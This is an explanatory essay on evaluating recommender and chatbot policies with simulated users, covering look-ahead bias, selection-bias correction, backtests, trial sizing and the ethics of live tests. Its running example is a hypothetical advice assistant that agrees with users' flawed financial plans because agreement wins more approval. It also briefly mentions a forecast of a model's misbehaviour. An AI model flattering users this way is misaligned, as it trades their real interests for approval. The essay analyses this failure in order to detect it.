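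Departures also affect how a developer should score a policy. Standard models of repeated choice assume that the system's decisions affect only the reward from each interaction. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) assumes that decisions also affect how long the user stays, and finds that always making the single best recommendation may no longer be the best policy. These results all come from mathematical models or simulations, which show how departures can distort a log but don't measure the distortion in any real chatbot's logs.

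### Labels that carry over the old agent's behaviour

Even a varied log can produce a simulator that fails to reveal improvements. *Controllable User Simulation*, by Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues at Google and Tel Aviv University (2026), identifies one cause in a common way of building controllable simulators, which let a tester request a particular kind of user, such as an impatient one. In the usual procedure, an automated annotator reads each complete conversation in a log and labels it, for example as "frustrated user booking a flight". The developer then trains a model to write the user's messages given the label. The paper cites SimulatorArena, whose user profiles also came from complete conversations, as an example of work that extracts labels this way.

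The label depends partly on what the agent did. If the old agent gave unhelpful answers, it caused some of the frustration, but the label records that frustration as a trait of the user. When a tester later asks for a frustrated user, the simulated user gets angry even if a new agent answers perfectly. The researchers call this look-ahead bias, because the simulator writes the user's early messages using information about how the conversation will end.

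Their simplest example is a shop where, when recommended, item 1 sells 80% of the time and item 0 sells 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its customers bought something, and the annotator labeled those conversations "purchase". A simulator trained on these labels first decides, with a 50% chance, that the customer is a buyer, and then acts accordingly. A new agent that always recommends item 1 would succeed 80% of the time with real customers but only 50% in simulation. An agent that always recommends item 0 would also score 50% in simulation, instead of the true 20%.

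The general result for an agent that produces a particular conversation is

simulated probability / true probability = average over labels z of ∏ₜ [P(z | conversation before reply t) / P(z | conversation including reply t)]

where both probabilities of the label come from the old agent's data. In the shop, a sale has a 0.5 chance before the recommendation and 0.8 after item 1, so the ratio is 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which is exactly how far 50% falls short of 80%. If the agent's replies had no effect on the label, every fraction would equal 1 and the bias would disappear.

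This failure can occur even when the data has no gaps. The old agent recommended both items, so averaging the records for item 1 would have given the right answer of 80%, and a simulator with no label would have learned it too. For the advice assistant, a simulator that set in advance whether each user would end up satisfied, using the 70% rate in the log, would report 70% approval for any policy.

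### How the error grows with length

The label can also distort what simulated users say at each turn. Suppose that users ask for A or B equally often, and that the old agent satisfies everyone who asks for A and half of those who ask for B. Two thirds of its satisfied users asked for A. A stricter new agent satisfies half of those who ask for A and a tenth of those who ask for B, so five sixths of its satisfied users asked for A. If a tester requests satisfied users, a simulator trained on the old agent's conversations will ask for A two thirds of the time instead of five sixths.

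Dividing the right probability by the simulated one gives 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B. Over the simulator's choices, this ratio averages 1 and has a variance of 0.125. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if the variance is at least η at every turn, the variance of the product of the ratios after T turns is at least

(1 + η)ᵀ − 1

With η = 0.125, this is 0.125 after one turn, about 2.2 after ten and 9.5 after twenty. A few simulated conversations would then need far more weight than the rest to represent real users, as happens when reweighting a log of long conversations. The researchers describe this as unavoidable whenever the new agent differs from the old one. But the theorem assumes a minimum mismatch at every turn, and some conversations may not have one, for example if a user's first message settles which label applies.

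### Three remedies and their tests

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose three changes to how developers train controllable simulators:

1. Use only traits fixed before the conversation, such as the user's goal or age.
2. Update the user's state at every turn. The simulator first writes down the user's current mood or intention, based only on the conversation so far, and then writes the message.
3. Tell the simulator which agent it is facing, by including the agent's standing instructions in its training and its prompt.

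They tested the second and third on conversations between real people and 13 shopping assistants with different styles, such as a long-winded expert and a very terse matchmaker. They trained the simulators on conversations with nine of the assistants and tested them on the other four. The table gives the variance in simulated users' total word count divided by the variance for real people, so 1 is a perfect match.

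| Simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed label, agent unknown (usual method) | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
| Fixed label, agent known | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| State updated each turn, agent unknown | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| State updated each turn, agent known | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

Word counts only approximate the ratio in the theorem, but they follow the predicted pattern. The remedies also brought the average closer to that of real people, who wrote 11.7 words per turn to the terse matchmaker. The usual simulator wrote 25.4, and the simulator with both remedies wrote 11.8.

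The results on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were less impressive. Simulators trained with labels summarising the whole conversation averaged 7.37 turns, compared with 4.31 for real people, and updating the state each turn reduced this to 4.78. However, 21.1% of the updated simulator's conversations contained highly detailed requests, compared with 11.5% of real ones. A simulator with no label came closer, at 11.3%, although its conversations were too short. The researchers say their method "resolves these distortions", but it resolved only the distortion in length, not the one in content.

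The closest test of the first remedy used profiles of traits such as how well the user understands computer systems. With these profiles, conversations averaged 5.19 turns, which was closer to the human average than with the whole-conversation labels. But an annotator had inferred the profiles from complete conversations, so they could still have reflected some of the old agent's influence.

Tennenholtz and colleagues set the simulated user's starting mood and a rule for how that mood responds to the agent, because a tester can't measure how well an agent calms people down by requesting a user who ends up frustrated. They ran 500 conversations with each of the four assistants. The table gives the share in which frustration emerged.

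| Assistant | Real people | Label "ends frustrated" | Average patience | Low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-winded expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
| Empathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Terse matchmaker | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |

The label made simulated users equally angry at every assistant. With average patience, their figures were close to those for real people. The low-patience figures differ greatly between assistants, which is useful for a stress test, but the study has no separate results for impatient real people to compare them with.

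These remedies stop the old agent's behaviour from leaking into the simulated user through a label, but they don't add data on how users react to behaviour that no agent showed. The nine training assistants covered a range of styles, whereas in its log, the advice assistant responds to mistaken plans in only one way.

### Correcting for which reactions are on record

Another approach is to adjust the log before fitting the simulator. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, distinguish two reasons why recommendation data are unrepresentative. Selection bias arises because people choose which items to rate. Exposure bias arises because people react only to items they have seen, so a missing click doesn't mean a person dislikes the item.

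Selection bias can be large. In a set of music ratings from Yahoo!, 24.6% of the ratings that users gave to songs of their own choice were five out of five. When the songs were random, only 2.6% were. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Dataset Biases out of the Simulation*, built a simulator called SOFA to correct for this. It predicts how every user would rate every item, and a simulated user clicks on a recommendation if the predicted rating is above 3. To fit the predictions, SOFA divides the error on each recorded rating by the probability that the rating would be recorded:

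total error = Σ over recorded ratings of [error / P(recorded)]

Suppose 10 of 100 listeners would rate a song 5 and the other 90 would rate it 1, for a true average of 1.4. If half of the 10 who like it submit a rating but only a tenth of the others do, the log has five 5s and nine 1s, which average about 2.4. Dividing each rating by its probability of being logged counts each 5 twice and each 1 ten times, which restores the average to 1.4.

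Huang and colleagues trained one recommendation policy in SOFA and another in an identical simulator without the correction. The policy in the uncorrected simulator consistently got more clicks during training. But when they tested both policies in simulators built from ratings of random items, the SOFA policy did better in most comparisons. A developer who had scored each policy in its own simulator would have picked the wrong one. The uncorrected simulator's users liked too many items, and training in that simulator could not reveal the error.

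The correction's benefit depended on the data. With the Yahoo! ratings, it raised the share of clicks and skips that the simulator predicted correctly from 76.1% to 88.9%. With a smaller set of coat ratings, the share went from 83.0% to 82.7%. In synthetic data with little bias, the correction made the policies worse over ten recommendations, possibly because it gave a few low ratings too much weight.

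For reweighting, the probabilities also have to be roughly right. *Debiasing Sequential Recommenders through Distributionally Robust Optimization over System Exposure* (2023) reports that reweighting did worse than no correction when a weaker model estimated what users had been shown. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) weights whole sequences of recommendations when fitting its simulator, and caps the largest weights so that a few records don't dominate.

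If happy users of the advice assistant are more likely to leave a rating, SOFA's method could correct the estimate for agreement. But like importance weighting and CausalSim, it needs overlap, so it can't supply an estimate for corrections.

Data from random choices can show whether a correction worked, but they are also rare. In *State Encoders in Reinforcement Learning for Recommendation*, Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2022) knew of only two public datasets that included ratings of randomly chosen items. When they used SOFA to compare ways of summarising a user's history, the best method for the music ratings was not the best for the coat ratings.

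### A forecast that came close

The strongest evidence that a simulator fitted to old data can predict how a new policy will perform comes from Hsu and colleagues at Google. New users of YouTube Music pick artists they like from a list that changes as they choose. The researchers wanted to test new ways of selecting which artists to show without giving many new users a bad first experience.

The team fitted two neural networks to the logs. One generates a person's musical tastes, and the other simulates, for each artist on the list, whether that person selects the artist and whether they stop. The team inferred tastes from the artists that earlier users had listened to most in the weeks after signing up. The simulated users then went through the sign-up process on YouTube Music's real software, with their data kept separate.

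The new policy favoured artists that the user seemed likely to select. The table shows the change from the old policy in the number of artists selected and shown, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Artists selected | Artists shown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (200,000 simulated users) | +1.36% (−0.11 to +2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live test (about 134,000 people) | −0.76% (−5.05 to +3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to +1.07) |
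| After launch (500,000 people) | +1.17% (−0.03 to +2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation's forecasts were close to the results after launch on both measures. They were also consistent with the live test, but that is weak support because the test's intervals were wide enough to be consistent with many other forecasts. The clearest success was forecasting the small fall in the number of artists shown, the only change whose intervals exclude zero both in the simulation and after launch.

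The team also compared three versions of a later policy. The simulation ranked them in the same order as a large live test did for artists selected. Only one of three smaller live tests, each using part of the same data, gave that order. The simulation got the order wrong for artists shown. The differences between versions were well within the margins of error, and a random guess would get the order of three policies right one time in six.

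Hsu and colleagues say that for this kind of success, the simulator needs data with enough variety, from different policies or from natural variation among users, and the new policy must not be radically different from the old ones. They say their study met both conditions.

### Testing the argument against Google's result

The simulator in the Google study learned only partly from the deployed policy's data. Reactions to the list of artists came from an earlier sign-up policy, but the information about people's tastes came from what they later chose to play. The earlier policy could still influence this listening through its effect on recommendations, but the researchers expected that influence to fade over several weeks as people searched and explored.

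The new policy changed which artists each person saw and in what order, but the old policy had probably shown most of them to somebody, so the log still contained information about most of the new policy's actions. The simulator had to predict how people would react to familiar actions in new combinations. This is much easier than predicting a reaction to something nobody has experienced, such as a correction from the advice assistant.

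Where the log had little data, the simulator relied on assumptions, mainly that people who like an artist will like similar ones. The team checked the assumption about similar artists against the data and found that people were more likely to select artists who resembled those they later listened to.

The simulator may have shared some of the policy's mistakes, because both used the same numerical descriptions of artists to judge which ones were similar. If those descriptions wrongly placed two artists close together, the policy might have shown the wrong artist and the simulated user might have selected it. The results after launch suggest that any such error was small for this policy, but a simulation alone could not have ruled it out.

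The study does not address case two. It forecast how many artists people would select, and the new policy was designed to show artists people would select. Even a perfect forecast of selections would not show whether those people went on to enjoy the service more.

### Reacting to an agent the simulator has never met

Meshi and colleagues ran a harder test of the claim that a simulator can't predict reactions missing from its data. They collected 4,146 shopping conversations between 897 people and two assistants, one helpful and one that misread requests, dwelt on irrelevant details and searched the catalogue badly. They built simulators using only conversations with the helpful assistant, either by fine-tuning a language model on them or by putting similar ones in its prompt. They then had the simulated shoppers talk to the bad assistant.

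The simulated shoppers became more frustrated, asked for clarification more often and accepted fewer recommendations, as real shoppers had. They adapted more realistically than a language model given only written instructions. One of the methods also worked when the simulator was fitted to data from the bad assistant and tested with the good one. A simulator fitted to one policy's data therefore isn't always limited to that policy. The underlying language model had presumably learned from its training text how people respond to unhelpful service.

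This is good evidence against the strongest version of the confirmation argument, but the researchers tested only one kind of change. Almost everyone dislikes an assistant that misunderstands them, so a language model can probably predict that reaction from general knowledge. People's reactions to a chatbot that tells them their financial plan is a mistake are less obvious. The simulated shoppers were also far from lifelike in other respects, and a classifier trained to tell them from real shoppers was right 99% of the time.

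The advice assistant's past replies affect how well a simulator can predict users' reactions to a correction. If the assistant sometimes asked users whether they had compared the interest rates on their loans, the log would show how people respond to a gentle challenge. The simulator could then predict reactions to a tactful correction with some confidence, and to a blunt one with less. If every reply had praised the user's plan, the predictions would depend entirely on the simulator's general assumptions about people.

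Hsu and colleagues point out that when the simulator is used as a filter, a policy it overrates will go on to a live test, which reveals its true value, while one it underrates may never be tested live. The simulator can therefore preserve underestimates, just as the deployed policy does. To avoid this, the researchers recommend sometimes running live tests of policies that look worse in simulation. How often to do so should depend on how uncertain the simulator's predictions are.

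## How much a simulated result proves, and what outside evidence adds

A test with simulated users can miss that a policy is stuck, meaning that an untried alternative would do better, or wrongly flag a policy that isn't stuck. How much a developer can learn from the result depends on both error rates and on how likely it seemed before the test that the policy was stuck.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the advice assistant is stuck. A probe compares agreement with correction and raises an alarm if correction does better. When the policy is fine, the probe gives a clean result 90% of the time. If m is the share of stuck policies that also get a clean result, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the policy is stuck despite a clean result:

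0.3 × m / (0.3 × m + 0.7 × 0.9)

| Share of stuck policies that pass (m) | Chance of being stuck after a clean result | Chance of being stuck after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.5% | 75% |
| 85% | 29% | 39% |

A clean result from the better probe cuts the developer's suspicion by more than half, while one from the worse probe barely changes it. A simulator fitted to the assistant's own log could easily be the worse kind of probe, because its predictions about corrections may repeat the assistant's mistake.

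The developer can estimate m by running the probe on policies already known to be stuck, such as old versions that lost to an alternative in a live test. A precise estimate takes many examples. If 6 out of 20 stuck policies passed, the 95% confidence interval for m would run from about 12% to 54%, and the chance that a policy is stuck after a clean result could be from 5% to 21%. The estimate of m will also be too low if the known cases were easier to detect than the ones nobody has found.

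### When an alarm deserves more weight

An alarm from the worse probe raises the developer's estimate of the chance that the policy is stuck only from 30% to 39%, because false alarms outnumber real ones. But false alarms may be rarer if the simulator's errors favour the deployed policy. For example, a simulator that underestimates approval of corrections will rarely score correction higher by mistake. If that reduced the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, an alarm from the same probe would raise the estimate to 87%.

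Alarms about the system's own behaviour also deserve more weight than alarms about users' reactions. If the assistant tells a simulated user to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the advice is still real, and a doctor can judge it. But a prediction that 75% of people would approve of a correction can't be checked by reading the conversation.

Some alarms are false, because language models often predict effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce 156 psychology and management studies with language models in place of people. The models matched the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, depending on the model. A simulator with both rates would raise an alarm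 about equally often whether or not there was a real effect.

Some of those missing effects may have been real but too small for the human studies to detect. By contrast, with enough simulated users, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A developer should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter and ignore smaller ones.

### Whether several simulators help

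The benefit of a second simulator depends on how much error it shares with the first. If its errors were independent of the first's, another clean result would lower the chance of a stuck policy from 12.5% to 4.5%. If it gave a clean result whenever the first one did, the chance would stay at 12.5%.

In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured this with six language models from four families. The models answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real survey results. Some estimates were levels, such as the share of Kenyans who would choose a certain answer. Others were contrasts, such as the difference in that share between Kenya and Japan. An estimate counted as wrong if it was clearly off by more than 10 percentage points.

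The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors. Comparing their answers can't reveal a mistake they all make, and the mistake remains when the answers are averaged. However, 65% of the shared part was the same in every country, so that portion cancelled out when Zerhoudi compared two countries.

This made disagreement between the models a better warning sign of error for contrasts than for levels. In pairs of one wrong and one right estimate, the models disagreed more about the wrong one 87% of the time for contrasts and 71% for levels. Guessing would give 50% in both cases.

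Acting on the warnings helped only modestly. Of the contrasts that the data could clearly classify as right or wrong, 63.7% were wrong. If researchers had referred the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement to human respondents, 54.8% of the remaining classifiable contrasts would still have been wrong. The data were too imprecise to classify about half of the remaining contrasts. A developer can use disagreement to decide which results to check first, but can't assume the rest are safe to use.

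A small amount of human data improved the estimated levels more. Zerhoudi used real answers from seven countries to estimate the error the models shared on each question, then subtracted it from their estimates for the other five countries. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The correction didn't change how much the models disagreed, so nobody could have found this error by comparing them with one another.

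### When comparing two policies cancels the error

Part of the simulator's error cancels in these comparisons, but Zerhoudi compared countries, so the results don't establish that simulators can reliably compare policies. Zerhoudi warns that researchers must test whether a simulator's bias is similar enough across systems. For the advice assistant, a developer can measure the simulator's error for agreement by checking it against the log. The log contains no corrections, so nobody can measure the error for corrections or confirm that the two errors are equal.

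Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect simulated and real results to differ. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, they point out that a language model uses the whole conversation to fill in whatever its instructions leave out about a user. A model told to play a 30-year-old man might play a serious athlete when one health coach uses technical language and a less active man when another speaks in general terms. The coaches would then be talking to different people, even though both simulated users started with the same description.

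This could reverse the result for the advice assistant even if every simulated user reacted realistically. Suppose, as before, that open-minded users approve of 90% of corrections, defensive users approve of 40%, and both approve of 70% of agreements. If 30% of users are defensive, corrections get 75% approval. But if a correction leads the model to play a defensive user half the time, simulated approval of corrections falls to 65%, below the 70% for agreements.

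Lin and colleagues tested for this by having an assistant praise or criticise a book or film, then asking the simulated users about traits the conversation could not have changed, such as race and political party. In a real randomised trial, the answers would have the same distribution in both groups, apart from chance. For most of the models tested, the distributions differed. Adding task-relevant details to each user's description often reduced the difference, but adding only general details such as income and education sometimes increased it.

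A developer could run the same check on the advice assistant, but the question must relate to the trait that shifts. Asking simulated users their age would probably not show that corrected users had become more defensive.

Simulated users may also respond more to being corrected than to the content of the correction. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports that simulated students who were supposed to hold a particular misconception behaved much the same whether or not the feedback addressed it. If simulated borrowers behave this way, a probe can't distinguish a sound correction from an irrelevant one.

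*From Plausible to Causal* (2026), which discusses using simulation to test rules for online communities, proposes a strict standard. A simulator is adequate if its outcome rates approximate the real ones both with and without the intervention. Otherwise, its results apply only to the simulated world. Showing that a simulator meets this standard for an untried policy requires evidence from outside the simulator.

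### Data the policy did not influence

One source of outside evidence is data collected independently of the policy. An early example is *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which studied a predictive policing algorithm from the company PredPol. The algorithm forecast where crimes would occur so that police could patrol there. It learned from police records, which are more likely to include crimes in places where police already patrol.

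Lum and Isaac used a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents, for Oakland, California. It drew on the 2010 census for residents' age, gender, race, income and home location, according to an explainer from the American Mathematical Society. The researchers combined it with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used illegal drugs.

Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug crimes in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The researchers ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. In a further simulation, patrols increased recorded crimes in targeted places by 20%, and the algorithm increasingly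 predicted that crime would be concentrated there.

The synthetic residents were useful because the survey they were based on did not depend on where police patrolled. A synthetic population based on arrest records would have repeated the bias in those records.

The comparison is limited because national rates of drug use may not apply to Oakland, some people hide their drug use from surveys, and drug crimes include more than drug use. The article describes the police data as arrests, but the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that the data also included reports that led to no arrest. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The study shows that the records were a poor guide to drug use and shows what the algorithm would have done with them, but it doesn't estimate what would have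 happened if police had patrolled elsewhere.

The developer of the advice assistant could survey people who have never used it, which would avoid the problem that dissatisfied users have already left. Records of human financial advisers correcting their clients would show how real people reacted, but people may take a correction differently from a person than from a chatbot.

### Checking a simulator against past changes

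A backtest runs a simulator on a past change and compares its prediction with what happened, as researchers did with Amazon's ordering simulator and with CausalSim. Ideally, researchers finalize the predictions before looking at the real results, as OpenAI did when forecasting GPT-5.4's misbehaviour.

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) reports a backtest at Amazon. An A/B test randomly shows people one of two versions of something and compares the results. The researchers took 67 comparisons from past tests of marketing material on a shopping service. For every comparison, a language model played 1,000 real customers from the original test, based on profiles of their behaviour, and predicted whether each customer would click on each version.

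The simulator correctly predicted which version would get more clicks 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always picking the new version. It also tended to predict improvements. The real effects were so small that repeating an A/B test on real people would give the same winner only about 69% of the time, so the results are too noisy to show whether the simulator had any real predictive ability. Its recommendations to launch, reject or remain undecided matched those from the real tests 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

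The simulated customers also reacted much too strongly to differences between versions. To correct this, Hut and Masoero simulated how customers behaved before each test, compared the results with what those customers had actually done, and used the comparison to adjust the later predictions. In 16 of the comparisons, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77. But when real effects are tiny, shrinking every prediction towards zero can greatly reduce this error without making the simulator better at picking the better version.

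Backtests need to measure whether a simulator predicts the effect of a change, because it can give realistic answers without predicting that effect well. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared simulated and real responses to 11 interventions, using data from 59,508 people in 62 countries. According to the summary in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), prompt changes that made the simulated answers more realistic did not reliably improve predictions of the interventions' effects.

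The same paper describes a more encouraging backtest by Ashokkumar and colleagues, in which a language model predicted 469 effects from 70 survey experiments. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects but overestimated their size. Simulators may therefore be better at predicting answers to survey questions than at predicting small changes in what people click on.

Even a successful backtest is weak evidence about a new kind of action. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) argues that checks on past changes can refute a simulator's assumptions but can't confirm that they hold for a new change. A simulator might correctly predict how users of the advice assistant reacted to shorter replies or a warmer tone and still be wrong about how they react to corrections. A past change in how readily the assistant agreed with users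 would be a more relevant test.

### How many real corrections a trial needs

A small randomised trial provides the missing reactions directly, and the size it needs depends on the question. Refuting the assistant's estimate that only 40% of users would approve of a correction takes about 15 corrections. Ten or more approvals out of 15 would occur only 3.4% of the time if that estimate were right, but 85% of the time if the true rate were 75%.

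Showing that 75% approval for correction is better than 70% for agreement takes far more. For two approval rates p₁ and p₂, the number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 75% and 70%, n is about 1,250. If the assistant keeps agreeing with everyone outside the trial, the agreement group can be much larger with no extra effort, and about 590 corrections are enough. The assistant still has to choose at random whom to correct, so that the groups are comparable.

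Fifteen corrections could give the developer a reason to continue by replacing the 40% estimate with a rough one near 75%, but they would not show which policy is better.

The developer also has to decide what to randomise. Reactions to rare corrections can mislead, so the trial could randomly assign some users to a frank assistant for several weeks. This requires more users than the formula suggests, because several reactions from one person provide less information than the same number from different people.

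### Combining a few real results with many simulated ones

Simulated users can make a trial smaller without replacing it. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, starts with the average real outcome and uses a simulator's predictions to adjust for chance differences between the people in the trial and everyone else:

estimate = average real outcome + λ × (average prediction for everyone else − average prediction for people in the trial)

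where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose 200 real corrections get 75% approval. The simulator predicts 40% approval for those 200 users and 42% for 1,000 others, which suggests that the people in the trial were slightly less receptive than average. With λ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 76%. The simulator's mistaken belief that approval is around 40% does no harm, because it affects both predictions and cancels out.

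The benefit depends on how well the simulator predicts which users will approve. If ρ is the correlation between its predictions and people's real reactions, n is the number of real outcomes and N is the number of extra predictions, the best choice of λ multiplies the required sample by

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

With five extra predictions for each real outcome, a correlation of 0.5 between predicted and real outcomes reduces the required sample by 21%, so a trial with 1,250 people per group would need about 990. A correlation of 0.2 reduces it by only 3%. The method still needs some real outcomes because it starts from their average.

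*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach and an extension for cases where predictions and outcomes are not linearly related. The data were existing ratings of films, jokes, songs and books, and language models predicted each person's ratings from that person's history. The methods needed samples up to 30% smaller to tell which of two items people preferred. But for some songs and books, extreme values made the confidence intervals miss the true average more often than they should.

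If the simulator predicts only which policy will win, the developer can make the statistical test more sensitive in that direction and less sensitive in the other, while keeping the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In the trial with 1,250 people per group, the ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting that correction is better. If the developer assigns three quarters of the 5% false-positive rate to the predicted direction, that chance rises to 85% when the simulator correctly predicts that correction will win and falls to 71% when it wrongly predicts agreement. A simulator that shares the assistant's bias would therefore make the trial more likely to miss the assistant's mistake. In Benomar and colleagues' experiments, predictions of this kind helped with films but could make the test worse with jokes, where they were less accurate.

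Persson and colleagues at Spotify studied a more ambitious method that uses past human data to estimate real results from simulated ones. It requires two assumptions. The first is that the version a user saw doesn't help predict their real reaction once the simulated reaction and the user's characteristics are known. The second is that the relationship between simulated and real reactions is the same in the new test as in the past data.

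The researchers tried the method on 417 past headline tests from the website Upworthy. Each test compared a headline that was a question with one that wasn't. Among real readers, questions reduced the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions implied a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The two best conversion methods gave reductions of 0.072 and 0.079 points, or 62% and 68% of the real effect. The researchers say these methods close the gap. Both estimates still fell short of the real effect, but the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

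The model underestimated the effect at Upworthy, but the simulated customers at Amazon reacted too strongly, so developers can't correct every simulator by shrinking its results. The conversion at Upworthy was also based on other tests that included question headlines. For the advice assistant, it could be based only on agreements, so applying it to corrections would mean assuming that the simulator is wrong about both in the same way. Persson and colleagues conclude that A/B tests on language models are "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to justify for new kinds of change, where simulation would be most useful.

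### The cost and ethics of trying it on people

Live tests take engineering work and weeks of waiting, and they expose people to versions that may be worse. *What People Almost Did* (2026) argues for simulating interventions first because trying them on real people is expensive and sometimes unethical. But keeping the deployed policy also has a downside, which is easy to overlook because nobody has to approve leaving the policy in place.

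In case one, both costs can be estimated. If corrections really had only 40% approval, a trial with 1,250 of them would lose about 375 approvals compared with agreeing. If the true rate is 75%, continuing to agree loses 50,000 approvals in every million conversations. Persson and colleagues express this trade-off as an expected loss, which a developer can minimise by choosing the size of the trial, n:

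loss = n × c + N × ℓ × P(the estimate is wrong by enough to matter)

where c is the cost per person in the trial, N is the number of people the decision will affect, and ℓ is the loss to each of them from a wrong decision. A larger trial is worth more when wrong decisions are costly or the action is unlike anything already tested.

The formula doesn't settle who should bear the risk. A trial of politely correcting a plan to pay off the wrong loan seems easy to justify, because a careful adviser would do that anyway. It would be wrong to encourage people with an addiction to use drugs to find out whether they approve, however much the developer learned. For the many cases in between, a developer could start with a few informed volunteers, have people monitor the conversations and set a rule for stopping early.

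Excluding vulnerable people protects them during the trial but leaves the developer with no direct evidence about how the new policy affects them. Simulation may not fill this gap. Hut and Masoero warn that if developers use simulators to choose which ideas to test live, they may filter out changes that would help people the simulators represent poorly.

A developer can also learn more from each participant by having the assistant choose at random among several kinds of reply. The developer can then reweight the same data to evaluate many policies that use those replies. Lécuyer and colleagues point out that data from an ordinary A/B test can evaluate only the policies in that test.

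### Measuring whether users end up better off

In case two, all these methods can measure approval precisely and still miss whether users end up better off. Real users approve of 70% of agreements and 55% of corrections, so a trial with about 160 people per group would probably show that agreement gets more approval. Adding accurate simulated users would only make this result more certain. But 80% of corrected users end up better off, compared with 30% of users the AI agreed with, and a trial that measured this could detect the difference with about 20 people per group.

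The smaller trial may still be harder to run. Approval takes a second to record, but finding out whether someone is better off could mean checking months later how much interest they have paid. It also requires evidence other than the user's opinion of the advice, such as loan statements that users agree to share.

According to Persson and colleagues, using simulated reactions to predict long-term results relies on two predictions. The simulated reaction has to predict the real short-term reaction, and that real reaction has to predict the long-term result. In case two, the second prediction fails however good the simulator is, because the reply that gets more approval leaves fewer people better off.

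A developer who asks simulated users whether they would change their repayment plan, then calculates the interest they would save, may still be measuring approval. Li and Ji found that simulated behaviour tended to follow simulated attitudes and did not respond coherently to how persuasive an intervention was. A simulated user who likes a correction may therefore say they will follow it, when a real person would thank the assistant and do nothing.

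The trial also has to follow up everyone in both groups, including people who stop using the assistant. Some users may leave because the correction annoyed them but still switch to paying off the expensive loan first. Counting only those who stay would miss people the correction helped.
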